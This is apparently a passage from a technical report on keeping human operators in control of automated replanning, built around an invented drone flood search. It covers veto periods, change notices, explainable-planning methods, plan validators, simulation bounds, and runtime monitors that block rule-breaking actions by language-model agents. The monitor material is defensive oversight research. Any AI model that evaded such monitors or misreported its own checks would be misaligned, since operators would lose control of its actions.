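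Even so, the pattern matters for oversight because the pilots approved every change in all three conditions. Asking for consent to a single proposal may keep the operator in control but weaken the knowledge they need to use that control well. Offering several solutions added about a second per request and a little more effort, without the loss of awareness. This seems worthwhile for a major revision when there is time, but probably not for every small repair.

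Some urgent events still justify asking. When a drone drops out in Ramchurn and colleagues' system, the planner suggests a new allocation, and people check it, change it if necessary and put it into effect. In their study of 40 participants, this arrangement led to lower workload and better replanning than allocating tasks by hand. The study compared it with manual planning, so it does not show whether the planner would have done as well without asking.

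### Matching authority to the situation

No experiment has tested a complete set of rules for granting authority, but the evidence supports choosing between consent and a veto by comparing the harm from a late change with the harm from an unchecked one. The planner can wait for an answer only until continuing the current plan would cause harm. If the operator misses a message about a change, the damage depends on whether they can undo the new plan.

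A change counts as reversible here if the operator can restore the old plan before the new one causes serious loss. A reversible change can become irreversible during a mission. For example, an operator can call a drone back from a new route only while it has enough charge to return to its search area.

A veto period must also be long enough for the operator to read and judge the proposal, and several veto periods should not end at once. When the operator has to approve a change, the designer must decide what the planner does if no answer comes. Usually it should switch to a simple fallback that people approved before the mission.

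| If the current plan continues | The operator can undo the new plan | Nobody can undo the new plan |
|---|---|---|
| Harm within seconds | The planner acts and tells the operator at once. Example: a drone climbs to avoid a helicopter. | The planner may use only a fallback approved before the mission. Example: a failing drone comes down in an agreed empty area. |
| Harm within minutes | The planner announces the change and acts unless the operator objects. Example: one drone takes over a leg from another whose camera has failed. | The operator must approve, and without an answer the planner uses the fallback. Example: a drone is ready to drop its only life raft, and keeps circling within its battery limit until someone answers. |
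| No harm expected soon | The planner makes small repairs and logs them, but the operator must approve larger revisions. Example: two changed assignments go ahead, but a switch from plan A to plan B waits. | The operator must approve after seeing alternatives. Example: a drone could drop its only spare radio to any of three groups that are safe for now. |

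## Showing what changed in a plan and explaining why

Approval and veto both depend on the operator being able to see what the planner proposes to change. A map of routes makes this hard because it shows where the drones are going now but not where they were going a minute ago.

### Changes that people miss on a screen

When a route changes on the map, the movement catches the operator's eye if they are looking at it, but an operator who is reading a message at that moment can find the change only by comparing the map with their memory of it. People are surprisingly bad at this, a failure psychologists call change blindness. *Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events* reports a considerable amount of it in naval command tasks, on a display with only eight objects of interest. Naval operators often have to search large displays, judge the situation and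 talk on the radio at the same time, so their attention may well be elsewhere when something changes.

One remedy is a change table, a sortable list of important changes detected by software. Selecting a row highlights the object on the map. In tests on a simplified air-warfare display, people with such a table found changes much faster and more reliably than people who relied on watching the display. A text list of events also helped people recover from an interruption more than a video replay did. But in a fuller simulation, where detecting changes was only one part of defending a ship, the table made operators more prone to miss changes, perhaps because they looked away from the radar to read it.

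An organisation should therefore test a change display as part of the operator's whole job. *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems* (van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen, 2018) treats performance, mental workload and the recovery of situation awareness after an interruption as separate effects. A test of a drone display should also measure them separately, since a table could speed up recovery but add to the workload.

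For the flood search, the table should have one row for each plan revision, with the individual drones listed underneath. A row for every drone would split the switch from plan A to plan B into ten entries with the same cause. An operator who returns after five minutes needs to see both the net difference between the plan they last saw and the current one, and the revisions in between. If the drones switched to plan B and back, there is no net difference, but a boat crew may have changed course because of the first switch.

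### What a change notice should contain

*Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) compares a plan with an alternative that a user has suggested, listing the actions kept, removed and added, and the difference in cost. The same comparison works just as well for two successive plans.

For a planner with several objectives, the record needs some additions. A leg that merely passes from one drone to another would appear as one removal and one addition, so the notice should list it as moved. A single figure for cost could hide a loss of coverage behind a gain in tracking, so each objective needs its own figure. The operator also needs the cause of the change and the time left to object. Here are two invented notices for the switch from plan A to plan B:

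| Item | After a change of weights | After a headwind |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Command post moved 0.1 of the weight from coverage to tracking at 14:20 | Drones measured a headwind over open water at 14:20 |
| Assignments | 7 search legs replaced by circling, 3 legs moved to other drones | 7 search legs replaced by circling, 3 legs moved to other drones |
| Coverage, A to B | 0.80 to 0.55 | 0.80 to 0.55 |
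| Tracking, A to B | 0.50 to 0.85 | 0.50 to 0.85 |
| Reserve, A to B | 0.60 to 0.55 | 0.35 to 0.55 (A's forecast was 0.60 at approval) |
| Time to object | No limit: the drones stay on plan A until the operator approves | The drones turn at 14:22 unless the operator objects |

The battery reserve row has to show plan A's score under present conditions, because flying plan A in calm air is no longer an option. If the software makes the easy mistake of comparing plan B with the forecast that the operator originally approved, reserve seems to fall from 0.60 to 0.55, and the headwind looks like a poor reason for the switch.

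Scores between 0 and 1 are less useful to an operator than to the planner, so a real notice would show them as square kilometres searched, people in sight and minutes of charge left on landing.

A long notice also takes time to read. Talamadupula and colleagues use the term "reverification complexity" for the effort of comparing an old plan with a new one to check that the new one will work. When a person has two minutes to veto the new plan, the cause, the deadline and the largest loss should fit on one line, with the rest underneath.

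### Finding the fact that broke the plan

Software can easily count the actions removed from a plan, but finding out why they were removed takes more preparation. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) lists "Why do I need to replan at this point?" among the questions a planning system should be able to answer. The person asking may not know what has changed, or may know but not see why it matters.

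Their method uses ROSPlan, a framework for running planners on robots:

1. When the planner produces a plan, ROSPlan collects the facts about the environment that the plan's actions depend on, such as a clear path between two points.
2. While the plan runs, new observations update a store of facts about the world.
3. ROSPlan compares every update with its list. If an update removes or alters a listed fact, the planner receives a notification.

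In their example, an underwater vehicle inspecting a structure observed at time 215 in its plan that there was no path between waypoints 32 and 36. The plan included a trip between those points at time 401. The explanation for replanning was the missing path and the later action that needed it, and it was available long before the vehicle would have reached the obstruction.

In the flood search, this works well when a helicopter closes part of the valley's airspace, because one leg of a drone's route depends on it being open. It works less well for the headwind, which lowers Plan A's score but leaves the plan possible, so no fact on the list has become false. A multi-objective planner would also have to record the forecasts behind each score and report any that change enough to alter the choice of plan.

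Fox and colleagues also include the opposite question, "Why do I not need to replan at this point?" An operator who can see that a strong current or wind is slowing the vehicles may wonder why the planner hasn't changed the plan. With the 5 per cent threshold from the earlier example, the answer might be that plan B is now better by 4.7 per cent, too little to justify turning the drones round. Without that answer, the operator can't tell whether the planner has accounted for the wind or has no wind reading.

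### Contrastive explanation: trying the operator's alternative

Operators may still disagree with a change once they know its cause. A contrastive explanation answers "why this plan and not that one?" by showing what would happen under the other plan.

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, first checked whether people ask questions that compare a plan with an alternative. They showed 15 people plans from three planning problems and collected 168 questions, of which 157 began with "why". About 90 per cent of all 168 questions made such a comparison. The most common type, with 75 questions, asked why the plan included a particular action. Another 35 asked why it used one action instead of another at a particular point, and 24 were about timing or order.

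Their method for answering has four steps:

1. The user asks a question, such as "Why is drone 4 circling over the school?"
2. The software turns the question into a constraint, here "drone 4 does not circle over the school", and adds it to the planning problem.
3. The same planner solves the new problem.
4. The software shows the new plan beside the original, with the differences marked.

The user can then add another constraint and repeat the process until satisfied with either the explanation or one of the plans.

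Suppose the drones switched to plan B because the weights changed, and the operator asks why they can't cover at least 0.70 of the flooded area. With that constraint, the planner returns the repaired version of plan A from the earlier example, and the operator can weigh its slightly lower score against the smaller disruption. If the drones switched because of the headwind and the operator asks to keep plan A, the comparison shows that plan A's reserve score is 0.35, which is a much better reason to accept plan B.

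The answer shows how much worse an alternative plan would be, but it may not explain why. Fox and colleagues give an example with two simulated rovers that have to collect samples and take a picture. When they barred the first rover from taking a rock sample, the plan grew from 53 to 63 time units and the second rover did everything. They then required the first rover to do something, and the planner merely added a pointless drive. The second rover did everything because the first could not reach the soil site and only the second carried a suitable camera, but neither alternative plan included this explanation.

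A planner can also satisfy the constraint without following the suggestion. If the operator insists that a drone fly one leg over open water, the planner may send it there and straight back, then continue with its original plan. Fox and colleagues suggest forbidding a return to the earlier state, but note that the planner can still rejoin the original plan a few steps later.

Speed was acceptable in most of Krarup and colleagues' tests. They generated 840 questions at random for 12 planning problems, and the median extra planning time was under four seconds for every problem. But for 86 questions the planner found no answer within the limit of three or six minutes, so an operator with two minutes to object can't depend on getting an answer in time. The planner failed on 30 of the 120 questions about removing an action, the type people had asked most often.

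Some of the alternatives were better than the planner's original plan. In one problem, adding a randomly chosen constraint shortened the plan by about a third because it happened to steer the search away from a poor region. So people can use contrastive questions to find weak plans as well as to justify good ones.

In the user study by Krarup and colleagues, twenty volunteers took the role of warehouse employees and questioned a plan. Ten saw the differences between plans highlighted, with the costs, and ten saw the two plans side by side without highlighting. The median response to whether the explanations were satisfying was "somewhat agree" in the group with highlighting and neutral in the other. The group with highlighting also asked more questions, 5.1 on average compared with 3.7. The paper reports a very small p-value for the difference in satisfaction, but a sample of 20 people could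 produce it only if the test treated each person's answers to several statements as independent. The study did not test whether either group could recognise a bad plan.

### Model reconciliation: correcting what the operator believes

A plan can look wrong because the operator has outdated information. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats an explanation as a correction to the person's model of the problem. The best correction is the smallest one that makes the planner's plan the best plan in the person's model too.

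One example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may fall over. Tucking in the arm also makes it crouch. A person who doesn't know this expects the robot to pick up a block, drive and put the block down, so the tucking looks like a waste of time. The software starts from the person's model of the robot, tries corrections one at a time and in combination, and works out the best plan after each. It stops at "moving requires a tucked arm" because that correction is enough to make the robot's plan the best one, so the person doesn't need to hear about crouching.

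In the flood search, the operator may still believe that the air is calm. If the software tells them that a headwind has cut plan A's reserve score to 0.35, plan B becomes the best plan in their model too. The software can leave out a closed road at the other end of the valley, since the closure doesn't affect the choice. If the weights changed instead, the software corrects the operator's model by giving them the new weights.

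Because the method produces the shortest sufficient explanation, it can omit important information when two things have changed. Suppose the command post has shifted weight to tracking and a headwind has also risen. Either change alone would make plan B the best plan, so the smallest correction contains only one of them. The operator might learn about the wind but not about the change in the mission's priorities. A change notice should therefore list every change to the weights or hard limits, whether or not the explanation needs it.

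Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the software has access to the person's model and that the person can plan as well as the planner. Neither assumption is likely to hold during a flood. The software could record which facts it has displayed, but the studies of missed mode changes showed that displaying a fact is little evidence that the operator knows it. Finding the smallest correction can also be slow. In *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017) tested a related program on rover and bartending problems, and it took between 53 seconds and 93 minutes to resolve ten differences between the models.

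The second paper also considers a planner that can follow the plan a person expects, so that it has less to explain. In its example, a robot is in a collapsed building, and the robot's commander has a map from before the disaster. In the paper's user study, the robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to the map. Plans that matched the commander's map needed no corrections but had an average cost of 16. A compromise with one correction had a cost of 8.5.

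The 27 participants played the commander and judged whether each plan was the best available. They earned 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Even when the plan was the best one on their own map, they asked for an explanation about a third of the time. The researchers think this was because the scoring encouraged caution and people find it hard to work out the best route themselves. Matching the operator's expectations therefore does not remove the need for explanations, and it would probably make plans too inefficient for a flood search.

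### Trade-off explanation: what was given up for what

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, explain a plan in terms of its objectives. For each objective, their software looks for a non-dominated plan that does noticeably better on it, then describes what that alternative would gain and lose. For example, a delivery robot might reject a route that is five minutes shorter because it would raise the expected number of collisions by 0.4. If no plan can improve an objective, the software reports that the objective's value is already the best possible.

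The software finds the alternatives by setting a limit on one objective, like the floors described earlier, so it can show the operator a compromise that no choice of weights would select. The designer has to decide how much better an alternative must be, because the operator learns little about the trade-off from two nearly identical plans.

After the weights changed in the flood search, such an explanation might read: "Plan A would raise coverage by 0.25 and battery reserve by 0.05, but lower tracking by 0.35. At the current weights, the gains do not outweigh the loss." After the headwind, plan A would raise coverage by 0.25 but lower tracking by 0.35 and reserve by 0.20.

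Multiplying each difference by its weight shows why the choice changed. The figures below are plan B's advantage over plan A:

| Objective | Before the switch | After the change of weights | After the headwind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | −0.125 | −0.100 | −0.125 |
| Tracking | +0.105 | +0.140 | +0.105 |
| Reserve | −0.010 | −0.010 | +0.040 |
| Total | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.02 |

Only the weights have changed in the middle column, and only plan A's reserve score has changed in the last column. An operator who disagrees with the new weights should raise this with the command post, while one who doubts the reserve score should check the wind.

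Sukkerd and colleagues tested their explanations with 99 people recruited online. Each participant received a list of prices, such as one dollar per second of travel time, and decided whether a robot's route through a building was the best available at those prices. In half of the scenarios the route was not the best, because the robot had planned with different priorities. Everyone saw the route with its expected travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. Fifty of them also saw one to three alternatives with an explanation of the trade-offs.

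The explanations raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 3.8, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.0 to 7.1. This does not mean that people were right 3.8 times as often. The published statistical model implies the following success rates for a typical participant and question:

| The robot's plan | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Best at the participant's prices | 68% | 89% |
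| Not the best | 44% | 75% |

Without an explanation, people failed to recognise an unsuitable plan more than half the time. They were just as confident about unsuitable plans as about suitable ones, averaging about 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 4. Explanations raised confidence by 0.42 points.

This is good evidence that trade-off explanations can help people find one kind of fault. It isn't clear which part of the explanation helped, because no group saw the alternative routes without the robot's reasons. The alternatives alone might have helped as much, since participants had prices and could use a calculator to work out whether another route was cheaper.

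Sukkerd and colleagues produced the sentences from fixed templates. A language model could word them more naturally and answer follow-up questions, but its text could also contain a wrong number or a plausible cause that had nothing to do with the switch. It would be safer to have the model reword a stored comparison and a separate program check every number, drone and cause in the text against that comparison. If anything didn't match, the system would use the template instead. Even then, a sentence can imply a false connection between correct facts, so the operator should be able to open the comparison itself.

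### When the operator's requirements conflict

Sometimes no plan can do what the operator suggests and still meet all the other requirements. Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, built a tool that answers "Why does the plan not do this?" by naming what the operator would have to give up. It calculates every minimal set of requirements that no plan can satisfy together. In their delivery example, no plan can both avoid a certain road and use the same truck for two particular packages, so the answer to "Why not avoid the road?" is that the packages would need different trucks.

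Eifler and Hoffmann tested the tool on six planning researchers from their own group. Each participant had up to ten attempts to satisfy the most valuable combination of delivery requirements. The three who could ask questions all reached a value of 9, after 6.3 attempts on average. Of the three who could not, one gave up after five attempts, and the other two used all ten and reached an average value of 8.5. Eifler and Hoffmann acknowledge that six expert colleagues are too few to establish an effect. The participants' complaints are more informative. Almost all began with an impossible selection of requirements, and the version they used could answer questions only about an existing plan, so it couldn't explain why their first attempt failed.

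The useful rule Eifler and Hoffmann propose for that situation is to report only the conflicts that involve a requirement added since the last attempt. For example, an operator with a floor of 0.60 on battery reserve might add the floor of 0.70 on tracking, when no flood plan could meet both. The software would report that these two floors conflict and leave out any conflict that doesn't involve the tracking floor.

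*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025), a thesis, extends contrastive explanation and model reconciliation to problems that mix separate actions with continuously changing quantities, such as speed or battery charge. Sarwar adds questions about how often an action may occur and whether a shorter plan exists. For problems with no solution, he also looks for a smallest set of conflicting conditions.

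Sarwar points out that a planner's failure to find a plan for such problems does not show that none exists, because no method can determine this in every case. He adds a separate search that can prove that no plan exists within a set bound. A drone display should also distinguish these two results. If it shows "no plan found in 60 seconds", the operator can still try a simpler request, but if it shows "no plan exists", the operator has to drop a requirement.

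### Explaining the step from one plan to the next

Most of these methods explain a single plan. Krarup and colleagues' software can answer seven types of question, but all of them concern actions in the current plan, and none is about why that plan differs from the last one. Fox and colleagues' method for explaining a need to replan and Eifler and Hoffmann's rule about recent requirements come closest to explaining a change, but both concern plans or requirements that have become impossible. In the flood search, plan A is still possible after either change.

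The log recommended earlier makes a fuller account possible. If it stores the weights, forecasts and model behind each plan, software can restore one changed input at a time and see which plan would win:

| | Calm air | Headwind |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | Plan A (0.67, against 0.64 for B) | Plan B (0.64, against 0.62 for A) |
| New weights | Plan B (0.67, against 0.64 for A) | Plan B (0.67, against 0.59 for A) |

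If only the weights have changed, restoring them brings back plan A, so they caused the switch. The same test works if only the wind has changed. If both have changed, plan B still scores higher when either one alone is restored. A notice that listed only the wind as the cause would then mislead the operator, who might expect the drones to return to plan A when the wind dropped.

For two stored plans, this takes only a few sums. A full search under each set of inputs could also find a third plan, but it takes longer. If the planner uses randomness, the software should use the same random numbers for each search, because otherwise the results might differ by chance alone. It is reasonable to guess that such an account would help an operator in a hurry, but none of the user studies described above tested one.

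### Faults that an explanation can and cannot reveal

The best evidence is for detecting plans with the wrong priorities. Sukkerd and colleagues' participants found these plans much more often when they saw the alternatives. Some evidence also supports using contrastive questions to find plans that the planner could have improved, since adding constraints sometimes produced a better plan. That result came from automatic tests, and an operator would still have to think of a useful question.

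A plan based on wrong facts is a harder case. Suppose an engineer loads a faulty battery table that gives plan A a reserve score of 0.35 when the true score is 0.60. A contrastive explanation would use the same table and show plan A running short of charge. The trade-off explanation would report a gain in reserve from plan B. Model reconciliation would try to correct an operator who was already right, although Chakraborti and colleagues' first paper allows for the person to dispute the correction and get the planner's model changed. All three explanations would accurately reflect the planner's calculation while making a bad plan more convincing.

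Neither satisfaction ratings nor a rise in confidence can reveal this problem. In the robot study, confidence and accuracy rose together, but every explanation used correct information about the building. A study of faulty explanations would have to include some plans built on false data and count how many of those the operators rejected.

Operators can more easily check the facts behind a plan change if the notice shows where each one came from. An operator who sees "Headwind, measured by drones 2 and 5 at 14:20" can radio a boat crew in the valley to confirm it. "New battery table, loaded at 14:20" should prompt the operator to ask who loaded it and to compare the table's forecast with the charge remaining on a drone that has just landed.

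## Checking a plan by machine before it runs

An operator with two minutes to object to a new plan cannot check every drone's route by hand. A program can do part of this checking in under a second. How much it can do depends on what the operator wants to know:

- Does the plan obey the model and its hard limits? A program can settle this fully, for the kinds of actions and limits it supports.
- Does the model match the world? A program can compare predictions with measurements and find errors that have already had some effect. It cannot find a helicopter that no sensor has detected.
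- Does the plan serve what people want? A program can check only the wishes that somebody has written down as goals, hard limits or weights.

### Stepping through a four-action plan

A plan validator checks a finished plan against the model. It can be much simpler than a planner because it does not have to search for a plan. It goes through the actions in order, checks that each action's preconditions hold, and updates the state with the action's effects. If an action takes time, the validator also checks any condition that must hold while the action runs. At the end, it checks that the final state meets the goal.

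Suppose the planner proposes four actions for a drone that starts at its base with a full battery and a working camera. The goal is to search the fields and return to base. In this simplified model, the hard limit is that the battery must stay at least 20 per cent charged until the drone lands.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects | Charge before and after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly to the school | At base | At the school | 100%, 85% | Passes |
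| Search the fields as far as the bridge | At the school, camera working | Fields searched, at the bridge | 85%, 50% | Passes |
| Circle over the bridge for 10 minutes | At the bridge, camera working | People at the bridge tracked | 50%, 30% | Passes |
| Fly home | At the bridge | At base | 30%, 15% | **Fails** |

The last action's precondition holds, and the action would achieve the goal. But two thirds of the way home the charge would drop below 20 per cent, so the validator rejects the plan and reports the action and the limit it broke. Circling uses two percentage points of charge a minute, so if the planner shortens it by two and a half minutes, the drone lands with exactly 20 per cent and the plan passes.

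The drone's charge falls steadily, so the validator only has to check the charge at the end of each action. A solar-powered vehicle is harder to check, because its charge could dip below the minimum during an action and recover before the end. The validator then has to solve an equation to determine whether the charge ever falls below the minimum.

### Who checks the validator

Howey, Long and Fox built the plan validator VAL for an international planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans (*VAL*, 2004). VAL can handle quantities that change continuously, such as battery charge, if they follow fairly simple equations. It also suggests repairs for failed plans, and its developers were using this feature in a space operations project where people and software worked on plans together.

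A planner is complicated software, and a fault that makes it produce a bad plan can also make it accept that plan. A second check is therefore useful even though the planner has already applied the model's rules. Howey and colleagues add that a separate validator is useful even if somebody has proved the planner correct. Such a proof shows only that the planner follows its developers' reading of the planning language, and another team may read the same language differently.

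Validators have faults too. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) report in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* that the validator VAL accepted some faulty plans and crashed on some correct ones. They wrote what they believe is the first formally verified plan validator. They defined a valid plan mathematically, then used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to show that their validator follows the definition. People still have to read the definition and agree with it, but it is about 50 lines long, while the corresponding code in VAL is 224 lines.

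Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, extended this work to actions that take time. Their validator agreed with VAL on every test plan and never took more than a second, although VAL was faster. The proof doesn't cover the code that reads the input files. The validator also doesn't support numerical quantities such as battery charge, so it would have missed the fault in the drone plan. An organisation could run both validators, rely on VAL to check battery charge, and hold back any plan that either one rejects.

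A validator also can't confirm a planner's report that no plan exists, because it has no plan to step through. Confirming such a report requires a separate proof, which is the subject of *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025).

To be fully independent of the planner, a validator needs separate data as well as separate code. If both use the same faulty battery table, they will make the same mistake. For the most important limits, the validator should take its figures from another source, such as the charge that drones used on recent flights.

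### Simulating many different days

The shortened drone plan passes with nothing to spare. If a headwind made the flight home use 10 per cent more energy, the drone would land with 18.5 per cent of its charge. A validator that assumes calm air can't show this, but a simulator can run the plan many times with different winds, battery conditions and equipment failures. ICAPS's *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems* (2005) included a paper on this problem, the robustness of plans.

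During a mission, the simulator can test a proposed revision before the operator sees it. Designers can also use the simulator before the planner enters service to estimate how often the planner's revisions break a hard limit.

If 300 simulated revisions under independently chosen conditions produce no violations, the true violation rate may still be above zero. If each revision has a probability *p* of breaking a limit, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.01. A planner with a violation rate above 1 per cent would therefore pass the test less than 5 per cent of the time, so statisticians call 1 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives approximately this bound.

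A violation rate of 1 per cent per revision can lead to frequent violations if the planner revises often. With 16 independent revisions a day, the chance of no violations that day is 0.99¹⁶, or about 85 per cent. That leaves about a 15 per cent chance of at least one violation, which means roughly one day a week with a violation. The 1 per cent figure is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the test, and the true rate may be far lower.

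To keep the daily chance under 1 per cent, the rate per revision must be below about 0.0625 per cent. Dividing three by 0.000625 gives 4,800 clean runs.

| Clean runs | Upper bound per revision | Chance of a violation in a day of 16 revisions, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 5% |
| 4,800 | 0.06% | 1% |

If each run takes 30 seconds of computing, 4,800 runs take 40 hours on one processor, so the number of runs is rarely the main obstacle. The assumptions are harder to satisfy:

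- The simulated conditions must occur as often as they do in the valley. Designers should also test rare combinations, such as a camera failure in a gale, but count those runs separately.
- The runs must be independent. If 300 runs share ten weather patterns and the weather decides the result, they are worth about ten runs, and the upper bound is 26 per cent.
- The planner must stay the same. One violation in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent, and if engineers then change the planner, they have to start counting again.
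- The simulator must behave like real drones and detect every violation. If it contains a false battery table, more runs will only repeat the error.

Whether the day's revisions are independent matters less. If each of the 16 revisions has at most a 1 per cent chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation that day is at most 16 per cent, however the revisions are related. If violations cluster in windy weather, fewer days will have a violation, but some will have several.

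Sampling can also miss a rare sequence of events. If the model is small enough, an exhaustive search like the one Rushby used to find mode confusions can check every sequence.

### Monitoring limits during the flight

Once the plan is running, a monitor can compare the plan's predictions with what happens. If the drone arrives at the bridge with 42 per cent charge instead of the predicted 50, something in the model is wrong even though the drone hasn't broken any limit. *As Expected?* (2026) applies this idea to language-model agents. Its system predicts the result of an action, compares the prediction with the observed result, and interrupts the agent if they don't match.

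A monitor for a hard limit has to act before the drone reaches the limit. The flight home from the bridge uses 15 percentage points of charge, so the drone has to leave at 35 per cent to stay within the 20 per cent limit, and an alarm at 20 per cent would come too late. The monitor should therefore keep calculating how much charge would remain after a flight home from the drone's current position.

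The drone still needs somewhere to go after an unsafe action is stopped. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in language-model agents. The system checks a plan before the agent acts, and a monitor later checks each action. When the monitor blocks an action, the agent can look for another route in the plan.

Checking the plan first can also reveal missing actions. A monitor can block an action but cannot make a missing one happen. In one set of tasks, the agent had to reread every file after writing it. The verifier built by He and colleagues checks that every path to a successful finish includes this rereading. In the flood search, a monitor can keep a drone out of closed airspace, but only a check of the whole plan can show that another drone will cover the area the first leaves unsearched.

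A revision that was safe when the planner proposed it can still cause trouble if it is delayed. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gives an example from text editing. An instruction to insert something after line 12 puts it in the wrong place, without warning, if the lines have moved. An instruction that quotes the surrounding text fails if that text is gone. A drone revision should likewise identify the plan it replaces, so that a late approval fails instead of changing a newer plan.

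### Approving a set of revisions in advance

If the planner revises 16 times a day, the operator could approve a set of permitted revisions before the mission instead of judging each one under time pressure. For the flood search, the planner might have permission to reassign search legs on these conditions:

- Every drone stays inside the approved area and lands with at least 30 per cent charge in the forecast conditions.
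- The revision changes no more than two assignments, and the total since the operator last approved a plan is no more than six.
- No rescue boat is following a leg that would change.
- The permission ends at sunset, or as soon as anybody changes the weights or the model.

A program checks each revision against these conditions and sends any that fail to the operator. The extra 10 points of charge allow for errors in the forecast. The limit of six changes stops small repairs from adding up unnoticed.

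Soteria uses a related method for customer service. It has a library of sub-plans for standard procedures, such as cancelling a flight booking. Each sub-plan specifies what must be true at the start and what it guarantees at the end. A verifier checks the sub-plans once. The language model then combines them, and the verifier checks every branch of the combination. In one test, 65 of 68 plans passed within the permitted number of attempts when the model could use the library, compared with 38 of 60 when it had to write everything itself.

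The operator risks approving plans that nobody has seen. Two revisions can each be acceptable but harmful together, for example if each takes a drone away from the same village, so the program has to check the resulting plan for the whole fleet. It would also help to show the operator the worst plan that the conditions allow, such as the one with the least coverage, before asking for approval. The tests by He and colleagues covered their software, not whether people are good at choosing such conditions.

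### Plans written by language models

Language models often write plans in ordinary language, and these plans must be translated before a validator can check them. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues had language models translate plans and goals for a model checker, an exhaustive search program like Rushby's. When OpenAI's GPT-5 did the translation, the checker could not process 6.9 per cent of the plans and gave the right verdict on 95.9 per cent of the rest. When GPT-5 judged the plans directly, it was right 99.6 per cent of the time.

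The formal check did worse because it depended on the translation. Some of GPT-5's translations passed even though they did not fully reflect the original plan. The model checker's proof applies only to the translation, so a person or another program has to check that the translation matches the plan.

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules from a request, translates them into temporal logic, and restates them in ordinary language for the user to confirm. A model checker then tests the plan against the confirmed rules, and the language model that wrote the plan has up to three attempts to satisfy them.

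Twelve people tried VeriPlan on everyday planning tasks, with all its features and with some removed. They rated the full version higher than the language model alone for performance, usefulness and satisfaction. Without the step for confirming rules, five participants gave up after at most two attempts because the system had misunderstood their rules and they could not correct it. The study reports no error rates for the plans, so it does not show how many mistakes the checker prevented.

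VeriPlan also has sliders for how strictly to apply each rule. A hard limit should not have one, because a lower setting makes the checker less likely to test the rule at all. In a task about escorting patients through a hospital, one participant set the slider for the rule against travelling without an escort to 70 per cent, although the instructions described the rule as a safety protocol. Four participants were unsure what the percentages did.

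Language models can also check plans, but they miss errors. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025), the model with the highest detection rate found 80 per cent of the errors in plans for household tasks, and 93 per cent of the errors it reported were real. When plans were repeatedly criticised and revised, the checker found nothing new to correct in 62 per cent of them after one round and 96.5 per cent by the third, but those plans could still contain errors it had missed.

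*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) reports a similar weakness in agents that check their own work. The ten agents it covers did so in 99.5 per cent of cases. When a check reported an error, it was right 92.7 per cent of the time, but the checks missed many errors.

He and colleagues measured rule violations before and after adding each part of Soteria. The table shows results for two language models on 50 airline customer service tasks. A task counted as a success if the agent got the right result without breaking a rule.

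| Version | Violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Tasks succeeded | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash | Tasks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| Plan verified in advance | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| Library of sub-plans added | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| Monitor added | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Checking the plan in advance prevented few violations. The agent could depart from the plan, and some plans ran without passing every check. The monitor blocked violations regardless of the plan, so a language-model agent needs a monitor even if its plan has passed every check.

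The zero violation counts are less impressive than they look because the monitor, if it works, blocks any action that would break a written rule. While auditing the results, He and colleagues found and corrected rules that they had encoded wrongly or left out. Even with the monitor, about four tasks in ten failed without a violation.

### Wrong plans that pass every check

The drone plan with shorter circling is consistent with its model, but it could still be wrong. For example, its route to the school might cross a helicopter's landing approach if nobody has entered the ban on flying there. The validator would then accept the route, the simulator would report no violations, and the monitor would raise no alert, because none of them includes the ban.

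A wrong weight is just as hard for a program to detect. A validator can recalculate plan A's total of 0.67 and confirm that the planner added correctly. But plans A and B are both valid, so if the command post should have given tracking more weight, every check will still pass and the drones will leave the people on the rooftops.

A false model is easier to catch once the drone is flying. Suppose circling uses three percentage points of charge a minute instead of two. The validator would still predict a landing with 20 per cent charge, but the drone would actually land with 12.5 per cent. A monitor that reads the battery would send the drone home after five minutes of circling, when the charge reached 35 per cent. This would protect the drone but cut the tracking time by a third. Somebody would have to correct the battery table before the next flight.

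Missing limits need a different test, because no measurement will reveal them before something goes wrong. Before the mission, helicopter pilots and boat crews can describe unacceptable plans, and an engineer can run those plans through the validator. If the validator accepts a route across the landing approach, the model is missing the rule that bans such routes.

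## Human review of machine-generated plans in hospitals and air traffic control

A plan validator cannot detect that someone has entered the wrong instructions, so a person has to catch the mistake. In radiotherapy, hospitals rely on staff to do this by reviewing the software's plan before a machine treats the patient. Researchers have planted errors in such plans and counted how many the reviewers found. In air traffic control, researchers have tested how people judge a machine's advice by showing controllers their own earlier decisions as if they came from the machine.

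### How software plans a radiotherapy treatment

Radiation that kills a tumour also harms healthy organs in its path. Planning software therefore sets the shape and strength of the beams to give the tumour a high dose and the nearby organs a low one. These objectives conflict wherever an organ lies against the tumour, as the rectum and bladder lie against the prostate.

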